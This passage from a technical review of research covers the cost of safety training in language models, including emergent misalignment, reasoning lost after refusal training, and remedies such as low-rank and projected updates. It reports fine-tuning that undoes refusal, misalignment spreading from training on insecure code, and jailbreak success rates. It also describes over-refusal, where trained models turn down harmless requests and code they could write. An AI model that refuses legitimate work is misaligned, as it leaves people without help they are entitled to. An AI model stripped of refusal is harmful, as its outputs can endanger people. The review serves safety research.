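- Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the harmless examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, on those that conflicted least, and on random ones. All three sets weakened refusal to a similar degree.
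- *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed the weights of Qwen3 8B during training on 5,000 harmless instructions and found that they drifted progressively toward a direction associated with danger.

### Emergent misalignment as an overlap of features

Overlap between features could also explain emergent misalignment, in which, for example, a model trained to write insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, link this behavior to features for particular personas. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, suggest that training on insecure code strengthens harmful features because they overlap with the features being trained.

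If training moves the activations by αd along the direction d for insecure code, it also changes the activation of any other feature j, with direction d_j, by

Δf_j ≈ α(d_j·d)

The closer the two directions are, the more the second feature grows. To test this, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 latents most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text in five models. They then measured how close the code latents were to the toxic ones and counted misaligned answers after fine-tuning on each kind of code:

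| Model | Cosine, insecure code and toxic text | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.21 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.14 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.17 | 81 | 11 |

The cosine similarity for secure code was only 0.04 to 0.08. In Gemma 2 2B it was 0.047, about what the closest of 100 random directions would give at the model's width. Bad advice about health, careers and the law was also closer to toxic text than good advice was.

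Within the Gemma family, the models with larger cosines gave more misaligned answers. This pattern doesn't hold across families, since Llama has the largest cosine but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Overlap also doesn't explain why secure code led to 56 misaligned answers in Gemma 2 2B.

The cosines may also reflect features that insecure code and toxic text share, rather than superposition. If the lists for the two kinds of text have latents in common, each shared latent counts as a cosine of 1, and about 17 out of 100 would be enough to raise the average from 0.05 to 0.21. In that case, making the model wider would not necessarily separate the two kinds of text.

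Minegishi and colleagues then used the overlap to filter training data. They took a mixture of secure and insecure code for Gemma 2 2B and removed the half closest to the toxic features. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half. The filtered model predicted insecure code about as well as the one trained on a random half, so the filter seems to have reduced misalignment without much effect on how well the model learned the task.

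A language model that rated each example for danger filtered the examples nearly as well, with 59 misaligned answers. The experiment therefore shows that closeness to toxic features is a useful signal, but it does not show that overlap causes the misalignment. The researchers note that a causal test would have to change the distance between the features directly.

### Disturbance can be measured without dividing up the space

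Shared directions raise the same counting problem as shared weights, so there may be no single answer to how much capacity safety behaviors take up. Suppose refusal uses ten directions, six of which also serve other abilities. Refusal then takes up ten dimensions if the shared ones count in full, four if they don't count, and seven if each counts as half. Which count to use depends on its purpose and can't be determined by measuring the model.

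Researchers can still measure how much two behaviors disturb each other by training one and testing the other. The result can differ greatly depending on which one they train. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent. In a model trained to answer science questions, the same amount of fine-tuning reduced accuracy on those questions by only about 10 percent.

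The new training greatly disrupted the models' ability to refuse but did not erase it to make room. The internal signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without any change to the weights.

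## How many bits a behavioral change takes

Researchers can measure how much information it takes to change a model's behavior without having to divide up shared weights and directions. The changes they have tested usually take between a few hundred bytes and a few megabytes, while a model with 7 billion parameters can probably store more than a gigabyte. But most of these tests involve skills other than refusal, and a change that takes few bytes to describe can still do a lot of damage.

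### The shortest program that changes a model

The task complexity of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ on a task T using a model's weights θ, can be written as

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

The minimum is over all possible programs P, and no general method can compute it. Experiments can only show that a program of a certain length works. A shorter one may exist, so every figure is an upper limit on the minimum.

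The researchers built three kinds of program:

- a prompt for the model
- compressed training examples, with a script that trains the model on them
- the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model

They counted the script and its data but not the model or standard Python libraries.

The three tested base models solved at most 30 percent of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K without help. A program of only 4,358 bits raised the largest, OLMo3 32B, to 72.2 percent. Most of that program is ordinary code. The script takes 3,704 bits if the program uses a prompt and 2,832 bits if it trains the model on a few examples, so the material about math takes at most about 1,500 bits, or 190 bytes.

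Higher scores require much longer programs. OLMo3 32B reached 78.4 percent with about 1.2 million bits. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as writing only in lowercase, all three models reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), although the paper elsewhere gives 25 million bits for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, reached its best math score only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its weights. That figure may reflect the search for short programs more than it reflects math.

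After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. The weights now contained most of the information that a program had to supply before, partly because the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training.

### How much a model can store

Whether 10 million bits is a lot depends on how much a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of fact the models must contain to answer as accurately as they did. They estimated that models store 2 bits per parameter for facts that appear 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. The capacity stayed the same when they reduced each weight to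 8 bits but fell to 0.7 bits per parameter at 4 bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* trained models on random tokens instead, which a model can only memorize. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. These averages come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size considered here.

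Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to low-rank adapters. On a small model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained all the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates for whole models as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in very small transformers trained on random labels, so the figure depends on the task and the training.

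The table shows what share of a 7-billion-parameter model's storage 10 million bits would take up:

| Basis for the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total storage, in billions of bits | Share taken by 10 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, with 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.20% |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 | 0.18% |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 7 | 0.14% |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 | 0.07% |
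| Random tokens | 3.6 | 25 | 0.04% |

Even on the lowest estimate, the instructions for following IFEval's rules would take up only about 0.2 percent of the model's storage.

### Estimates from safety data

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test refusal. The nearest estimate comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, who repaired chat models that had stopped refusing. They first fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful answers. They then trained each one on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

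| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The example has 99 characters, or about 800 bits uncompressed. With a training script as short as the one Vergara-Browne and colleagues used, the whole program would take about 3,600 bits.

This is what it took to restore refusal, but creating it could take more. The models had already learned to refuse, and the harmful training had probably suppressed that ability without deleting it. The main results don't show whether the repaired models refused harmless requests more often.

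*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) started from base models instead and, according to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, changed only the output layer, which turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token. That was enough to make the models safe and stop them producing toxic text, but they still did worse than chat models on math and TruthfulQA. The base models' final activations must therefore have contained enough information to tell when to refuse. The experiment doesn't give a useful estimate of how many bits the change takes, because an output layer has many weights and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found much shorter programs for other tasks.

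### Safety training that starts from sparse features

Low-rank training gives another upper limit, because a small adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, trained three base models to respond safely using a method they call SAILS. A low-rank update changes a weight matrix from W to W + BA, where the columns of B are the directions the update can write to. These columns usually start out random or at zero. SAILS instead builds 16 starting columns for each chosen layer from the directions of the sparse autoencoder latents whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers.

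The researchers trained on 11,532 safe responses and 2,883 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged safe:

| Base model | Before training | All weights trained | Ordinary low-rank update | SAILS | Developer's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
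| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 97.8 |

These rates may overstate how well the models learned to refuse. In one of the paper's sample answers, the model responds to a request about smuggling drugs by asking who the user's favorite superhero is, which is harmless but isn't a good refusal.

SAILS starts in the subspace built from the latents but moves away from it during training, and by the end the directions had turned by an average of 41 to 54 degrees. A penalty for leaving the subspace limited the turn to 10 to 13 degrees, and in Gemma 2 2B this lowered the share of safe answers only slightly, to 95.2 percent. The number of directions mattered more. The share of safe answers was 86.2 percent with one direction per layer, 96.8 percent with 16, and 92.4 percent with 32.

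The paper reports that SAILS trains 0.19 to 0.24 percent of a model's parameters. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapters stored less per parameter than the full model, so the safety update could fill at most roughly that share of the model's storage. The true share may be much smaller, because the SAILS paper's formula gives about 295,000 parameters, or 0.01 percent of the model, for an adapter with 16 directions in each of four layers of Gemma 2 2B.

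### Why a short description can hide a large cost

The number of bits needed to describe a behavioral change depends on the form of the description. Zhang and colleagues found that 20 directions per weight matrix held 86 to 95 percent of the energy in the gradient from a safety example, and that an update along those directions was enough to restore refusal. In Llama 2 7B, writing out 20 directions for every matrix would take about 50 million numbers, or 800 million bits at 16 bits each. The safety example takes only 800 bits and produces a similar update, because the gradient is computed using the model's weights, which contain the remaining information.

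In an extreme case, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*) used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices converted those numbers into weight changes in every layer.

The model probably didn't learn much new math. The researchers suggest that it already had the knowledge and may only have learned to write longer answers. The same model scored 88 percent in another of their tests before any training, so much of the gain may reflect the test's format.

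The length of a description also doesn't measure how much representational capacity a behavior uses while the model runs. The prompt "Refuse dangerous requests" is only 200 bits long, but to follow it, the model still needs all its features for recognizing danger.

A change with a short description can also do a lot of damage. A program that sets every weight to zero is very short, but it erases everything the model knows. In a less extreme example, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety data in several ways, so the amount of information available to learn was the same each time. On multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and reading, the model averaged 0.670 after SAILS and 0.339, about what guessing would give, after all its weights were trained.

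The loss therefore can't come from the number of bits in the safety data. It more likely came from general damage to the model, caused by training all the weights with these settings. Low-rank updates can also help preserve reasoning during safety training. The results for the two Gemma models are harder to interpret because their scores were not far above guessing even before training.

### How much ordinary training writes

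Ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest description of a behavior, so it could store much more than the behavior needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite work that compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that would be about 7 billion bits, or half of what it could store at 2 bits per parameter.

But this greatly overstates how much new information the model has learned. Anyone with the original model, the training data and the training script can reproduce the fine-tuned weights, so the change can't contain more information than the data and script do. The 395,000 math examples that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used compress to about 30 million bits. If each of the 14,415 examples in Wang and colleagues' safety training contained 1,000 bits, the total would be about 14 million bits, or roughly 0.1 percent of what Llama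 3.1 8B could store at 2 bits per parameter.

The same argument gives a much weaker limit for a developer's whole post-training. OLMo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens. At 1 bit per token, that is 45 billion bits, more than a 7-billion-parameter model could store under any of the estimates above. Only part of that data concerns safety, but nearly every example reply has a persona and tone.

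The training method affects how much of the available information a model stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways, and both brought it to about 94 percent accuracy. Supervised training, in which the model copies example answers, stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, stored about 57 bits.

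The difference was larger when the researchers planted random eight-digit numbers in the training answers for another task. Supervised training stored 23.8 of the 26.4 bits in each number that appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model never produced those numbers on its own and so was never rewarded for them.

Training on written refusals could therefore make a model memorize names or phrases that it doesn't need to refuse. For predictable answers, the waste seems small, since 193 bits is about a tenth of a bit per example. Neither experiment measured what the model forgot. Researchers could measure this by filling a small model with random sequences, training it to refuse, and counting how many bits of those sequences it lost. Comparing that loss with the loss from the same amount of training on harmless text would show how much came from learning to refuse.

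## Reasoning lost after safety training, and how it was kept

The strongest evidence that safety training can substantially reduce a model's abilities comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on 1,000 safety examples, and its average score on three hard tests of mathematics and science fell from 63 to 32 percent. If the score fell because safety behaviors took up capacity needed for reasoning, then researchers' small estimates of that capacity, measured in directions, weights and bits, would be badly misleading.

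### Half the score lost after 1,000 examples

Huang and colleagues studied a simplified, two-stage version of how developers produce a safe reasoning model. The first stage trains an ordinary chat model to reason. The researchers started with three models that had already been through this stage, s1.1, LIMO and one from DeepSeek, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. In the second stage, they trained all the weights of each model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, going through the data five times.

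They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every answer begins with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and continues with a short refusal. In SafeChain, another reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought about each request. The results for s1.1, in percent, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
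| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. AIME has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40 to 30 percent is a difference of three problems. The 43-point fall on MATH-500 is far too large to be chance, and it left the model worse at mathematics than it was before reasoning training.

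The other two models lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost 1 point and LIMO lost 8.

Some of these results fit poorly with a shortage of capacity. DirectRefusal damaged reasoning more than SafeChain did, although it contains much less to learn, since the thought is the same in all 1,000 examples. This comparison isn't decisive, because DirectRefusal also made the models much safer. LIMO provides clearer evidence. After training on SafeChain, it lost 8 points on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before (30.5 percent, up from 29.5).

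### A test with the size of the model fixed

If a model can only become safe by giving up some capacity it uses for reasoning, then every method that makes it equally safe should cause at least the resulting loss in reasoning. If one method lowers reasoning scores by 30 points and another by 5, the capacity needed for safety can explain at most 5 of the 30 points. The smallest loss from any method is therefore an upper limit on how much reasoning the model must lose to make room for that level of safety.

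This fixed-size test is valid only if the models are equally safe in fact, not just on the benchmark. The better method must also not raise reasoning scores in an unrelated way, such as through extra math practice, because that could hide a loss.

The test also can't show that a method that reduced reasoning displaced nothing. If training stored more than safety needs, the excess could displace other things, but a developer could avoid that loss without a larger model.

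### Changing fewer directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that training all the weights changes the model in many directions that have nothing to do with safety. They measured this with the stable rank of the change ΔW to each weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions it uses:

‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂²

The stable rank of a weight change ΔW is the sum of the squares of its entries divided by the square of the largest stretch it applies to any vector of length one. Training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on DirectRefusal produced changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

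The researchers then trained this model and two others, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the same data using low-rank updates to the MLP layers. With rank-1 updates, which let each matrix change in only one direction, the models became about as safe as the fully trained ones on two sets of harmful requests. Their scores on AIME, GPQA and two coding tests stayed close to the original models' scores. Of the ranks the researchers compared in the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.

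Even smaller updates worked. Each MLP layer in this model has three matrices. Changing only the up-projection matrix in 16 middle layers out of 48 worked as well as changing it in every layer on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on code. The up-projection is 5,120 by 13,824, so this update consists of about 300,000 numbers, or 0.002 percent of the model's parameters. At the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, it could store at most about a million bits.

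Xue and Mirzasoleiman also give a mathematical example in which a model forgets a task even though it has room for both. A matrix W has learned a base task and is then trained on a second task whose inputs are at right angles to those of the first. The sum of the two solutions would perform both tasks almost perfectly, but training all the weights to completion erases the base task. This happens because the inputs for the second task contain a little noise along the directions that the base task uses, and the model predicts the second task best by ignoring those directions.

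A low-rank update can't erase as much. If its rank exceeds what the second task needs by Δ, the loss on the base task is at most about

C · Δ / D

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and D is the stable rank of the base task's solution. With one rank too many, the limit is 6.5 percent of C when D is 15.5, and 0.8 percent when D is 118.5. On this account, reasoning survives because it is spread over many directions while refusal needs few. But the example is linear and assumes that training runs to completion, whereas actual safety training stops much earlier.

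Low-rank training doesn't always work. It gave a poor balance when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on an ordinary chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so has a smaller D, although the model was also much smaller. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports a worse failure in Llama 3.1 8B. After two stages of safety training, the model's IFEval score fell from 67 to 43 percent when all the weights were trained, and to 17 percent with low-rank updates. The low-rank updates used twice the learning rate that Xue and Mirzasoleiman chose, so the size of the steps may matter as well as the number of directions.

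Part of the loss from full training came from models refusing to write code that they were still able to write. The standard version of the coding tests starts each answer with a line that introduces a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it led the fully trained models to write code that they would otherwise often have refused to write.

### Safety data in the model's own words

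Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause of the lost reasoning in the safety training data. Other models or people usually write the safety examples, so training on them also teaches the model to write in an unfamiliar way. Before training the model, the researchers had it restate each example's chain of thought and answer in its own words. When a restatement ran too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original.

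They then trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 on either version of three datasets, each with about 1,000 examples. They measured reasoning by the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and safety by the average percentage of safe answers on three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
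|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The R1-ACT results come closest to the conditions of the fixed-size test, because the two safety-trained versions of the model reached the same average safety score and differed by only 0.1 points on a fourth safety test. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. One version lost 36.7 points of reasoning and the other lost 15.5. Since the two scored about the same on safety, the capacity needed for safety can't explain at least 21 of the 36.7 points.

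Combining the two remedies, rewritten DirectRefusal data and a rank-16 update, removed the average reasoning loss. The model scored 98.7 on safety and 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above its starting reasoning score. Its MATH-500 score fell by 0.6 points, compared with 71 points after full training on the original data.

In the same experiment, a low-rank update on the original data had no effect on the average safety score, which is hard to reconcile with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's success on the same dataset. The learning rate was a fifth of theirs, so the model trained on the original data may not have trained enough. This concern doesn't affect the result for the rewritten data, where the model became safe.

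Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to the shift in how the model writes. In one experiment with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent as they increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all. The trained model's solutions to mathematics problems also became more similar to the original model's. But this similarity partly measures the same damage, because a model that answers a mathematics problem with a stock refusal scores low on both similarity and accuracy.

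The effect of wording is also consistent with the model wasting capacity on unfamiliar phrasing. A model can already predict text in its own style fairly well, so it has less to memorize from a rewritten example than from one in an unfamiliar style. The model didn't need the unfamiliar phrasing to be safe, but the experiment can't show whether learning it used up capacity or only taught the model a harmful habit.

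### Removing the part of an update that affects other abilities

Two other methods keep the safety data as they are and remove part of each update. The first comes from Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. Let the columns of K be the inputs that a weight matrix W receives while the model reads general text. An update Δ changes the outputs from WK to

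(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

If ΔK = 0, the outputs on this text stay the same. To approximate this, the researchers recorded K for 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and coding text. They found the directions along which these inputs are close to zero, made them the columns of a matrix Û, and replaced each gradient G with GÛÛᵀ. The model can then learn only along directions in which general text has almost no component.

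If this held exactly in every layer, each layer would keep receiving the same inputs for the protected text, so the directions would stay valid throughout training. This is an advantage over updates that start at right angles to an ability but can later turn toward it.

Niu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with another model rewarding safe answers. They also ran several earlier methods, including W-DOOR, which trains a model toward safe answers and away from harmful ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the results in percent were:

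| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 37.8 | 24.1 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 15.2 | 22.2 |
| Niu and colleagues' method | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 39.0 | 24.1 |

The two trained models are equally safe on HarmBench, and each is safer than the other on some of the remaining tests. But W-DOOR halved the MATH score, while the other method kept every mathematics and coding score at or very near its original level. The projection seems to have preserved these scores, because the same reinforcement learning without it made the models safe but considerably lowered their general scores. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevented that loss, but left the models much less safe.

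One of their experiments supports the idea of competition for room. Increasing the protected text from 500 to 2,000 samples raised general scores but reduced safety, because fewer unused directions remained. A similar effect appears in Young's tax rate when more features count as capabilities to protect. But keeping every output of every layer unchanged is much stricter than keeping an ability, since a model can solve an equation correctly with slightly different activations.

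*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a looser condition. It computes the gradients for two small sets of examples, 200 of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and removes their directions from each safety gradient g:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are the two directions, which are at right angles to each other. A small step along g̃ should leave performance on both sets of examples unchanged. The method blocks only two directions at a time in a space with billions of dimensions, one for each weight. This can free very little storage, so any ability the method preserves was probably being damaged by interference.

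Supervised safety training on 10,000 examples lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's IFEval score from 64.3 to 57.3 percent, but only to 63.0 percent with the projection. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the score fell from 3.3 to 0.8 percent without the projection and rose to 3.6 percent with it. The model trained with the projection was slightly less safe on some tests. For example, it refused 58 percent of toxic requests from real conversations, compared with 64 percent for the model trained without it.

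The SimpleQA result is especially relevant because a model should lose facts if safety training overwrites its storage. But protecting only a direction computed from 200 grade-school mathematics problems kept the SimpleQA score at 3.4 percent, and a gradient from arithmetic seems unlikely to protect obscure facts from being overwritten. More likely, ordinary safety training made the model less willing to answer, and most gradients from question-answering data include a general tendency to answer.

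The protected directions also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When the researchers computed them only once, at the start, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.0 percent. This is further evidence that directions at right angles when training starts don't stay at right angles.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies in DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. After a warm-up on 100 examples, it uses reinforcement learning with four rewards. A grading model checks whether the chain of thought assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers something useful.

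To prevent forgetting, the researchers mix in mathematics, code and other reasoning problems with checkable answers. They also compare the safety gradient g_s with the reasoning gradient g_r at each step. If the two conflict, so that their dot product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

If g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.3, 1), the corrected gradient is (0, 1). If g_s = (0.3, 1), the safety update also helps reasoning, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Unlike Young's tax rate, this rule depends on the sign of the overlap.

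The table shows the results for two of the models, in percent. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and HumanEval and LiveCodeBench test programming.

| Model | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 53.2 | 56.7 | 92.8 | 89.6 | 39.8 | 48.6 |
| 7B, after training | 98.4 | 56.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 33.7 | 50.4 |
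| 14B, original | 56.0 | 66.7 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 50.0 | 67.7 |
| 14B, after training | 100.0 | 70.0 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 51.2 | 64.6 |

In the 671-billion-parameter model, the share of chains of thought that passed a safety test rose from 38 to 73 percent, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Safety training for these models included reasoning problems, which could have hidden a loss of reasoning ability, but they don't seem to have hidden much in mathematics. Trained without them, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 90.6 percent on MATH-500, about two points below the original. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 33.7 percent when training included both the reasoning problems and the gradient correction, 30.1 percent without the reasoning problems, and 32.5 percent without the gradient correction. Forgetting and conflicting gradients therefore explain some of the damage to this model's programming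 ability, but most of the six-point loss remains.

### The case for a remaining cost

That programming loss is one of the better candidates for a case of safety training taking up capacity. Judging by the scores, the LiveCodeBench test had 166 problems, and the model solved 56 instead of 66. A difference of this size in a single comparison could be partly chance, but Sun and colleagues also report scores for six other ways of training the same model, and all were below the original's. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's low-rank updates raised this model's scores on HumanEval and another coding test, but those tests are easier, and nobody seems to have measured the updates' effect on LiveCodeBench.

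Other losses shrink when the method changes. Full training on rewritten DirectRefusal data still lowered the small s1.1's MATH-500 score by 16 points, but adding a low-rank limit reduced the loss to 0.6 points. In the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, rewriting reduced the MATH-500 loss from 18 points to 8, and nobody has reported results for rewriting combined with the low-rank limit at that size. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 14-billion-parameter model still had a small gap on AIME and on code. They narrowed the gap on some tests by removing the part of the update that overlapped with the strongest directions of the original weights, which suggests that interference caused some of the gap.

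A more serious objection is that the models may have learned an easier behavior than the one developers want. Xie and colleagues found that 10 examples were enough to make 88 to 98 percent of answers safe, but the models also refused between 48 and 70 percent of harmless XSTest requests. With about 1,000 examples, models trained on two of the three datasets still refused around 50 percent of them. A rule such as "refuse anything that sounds dangerous" probably takes up much less capacity than careful judgment, and a math test wouldn't reveal which one a model had learned.

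This affects Sun and colleagues' results too. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table refused 48 percent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 5 percent before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced that rate to 22 percent but lowered average safety by about three points. None of the 14 benchmarks that Niu and colleagues use for their main results measures over-refusal.

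Models that keep more of their reasoning ability may be less safe against disguised requests. In the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, rewriting the data preserved 13 points of reasoning performance, but safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 92 to 82 percent, so the models compared were not equally safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* found the opposite with an attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 32 percent of requests after ordinary supervised training and 26 percent with the projection. In preference training, where the model learns to favor one of two answers, it succeeded on 54 percent without the projection and 24 percent with it. Protecting general abilities therefore doesn't necessarily weaken safety, but the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time, so the models need much more safety training.

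The benchmarks also cover little of what a model knows. SimpleQA is the only one aimed at obscure facts, which a model with no spare capacity would probably lose first. The model scored only 3.3 percent on it to begin with, so the test can't detect the loss of most facts the model knows.

Models of the same size became about as safe while keeping most or all of their reasoning when training changed fewer directions, used more familiar wording or avoided conflicts with other abilities. The capacity that safety takes up is therefore not the main cause of the largest reasoning losses, at least for refusal as these benchmarks measure it. Most of the damage looks like interference and unnecessary refusal. Even perfect scores would not show that safety takes up no capacity, since the models may have had some to spare, so this fixed-size test is weak evidence of how much it takes up.

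## Whether the cost grows in small models or with robust safety

If safety behaviors take up capacity, safety training should reduce performance more in small models than in large ones, because small models have less spare capacity. The reduction should also be larger when developers train for more robust safety, such as refusals that persist despite unusual wording or later training. Researchers have compared model sizes since 2021, but have tested the effect of robustness mostly indirectly.

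### Early evidence that small models lose more

Bai, Jones and colleagues trained assistants in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). People chose between pairs of replies, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers compared each assistant with the model it was trained from on seven tests, including MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

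The small models lost accuracy. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples, an effect the researchers called an "alignment bonus", and did about as well as before when it contained some. Among models first fine-tuned on Python code, the small ones also got worse at programming on HumanEval, while the large ones got better.

If safety training took up capacity, small models would show losses like these, but other causes would produce them too. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from replies unlike their own. Unfamiliar wording also caused much of the damage in reasoning models. Training was less stable in the small models, and Bai and colleagues expected large models to forget less during fine-tuning.

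Askell and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in programming, where their alignment prompt lowered the scores of small models and slightly raised those of large ones. The small models' scores fell even though the prompt didn't change their weights.

The preference models provide a more direct test of competition for capacity, because a single model has to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5 percent in the 52-billion-parameter one. One would expect the larger model to lose less accuracy if capacity were scarce in the smaller one, but the larger model may also have been better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

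### Size in newer models

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much training models of different sizes need to reach the same safety target. The effort is modeled as

B(N) = aN^α

where N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than size. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters using low-rank updates. The last column of the table shows what each fitted exponent implies for a model 144 times larger.

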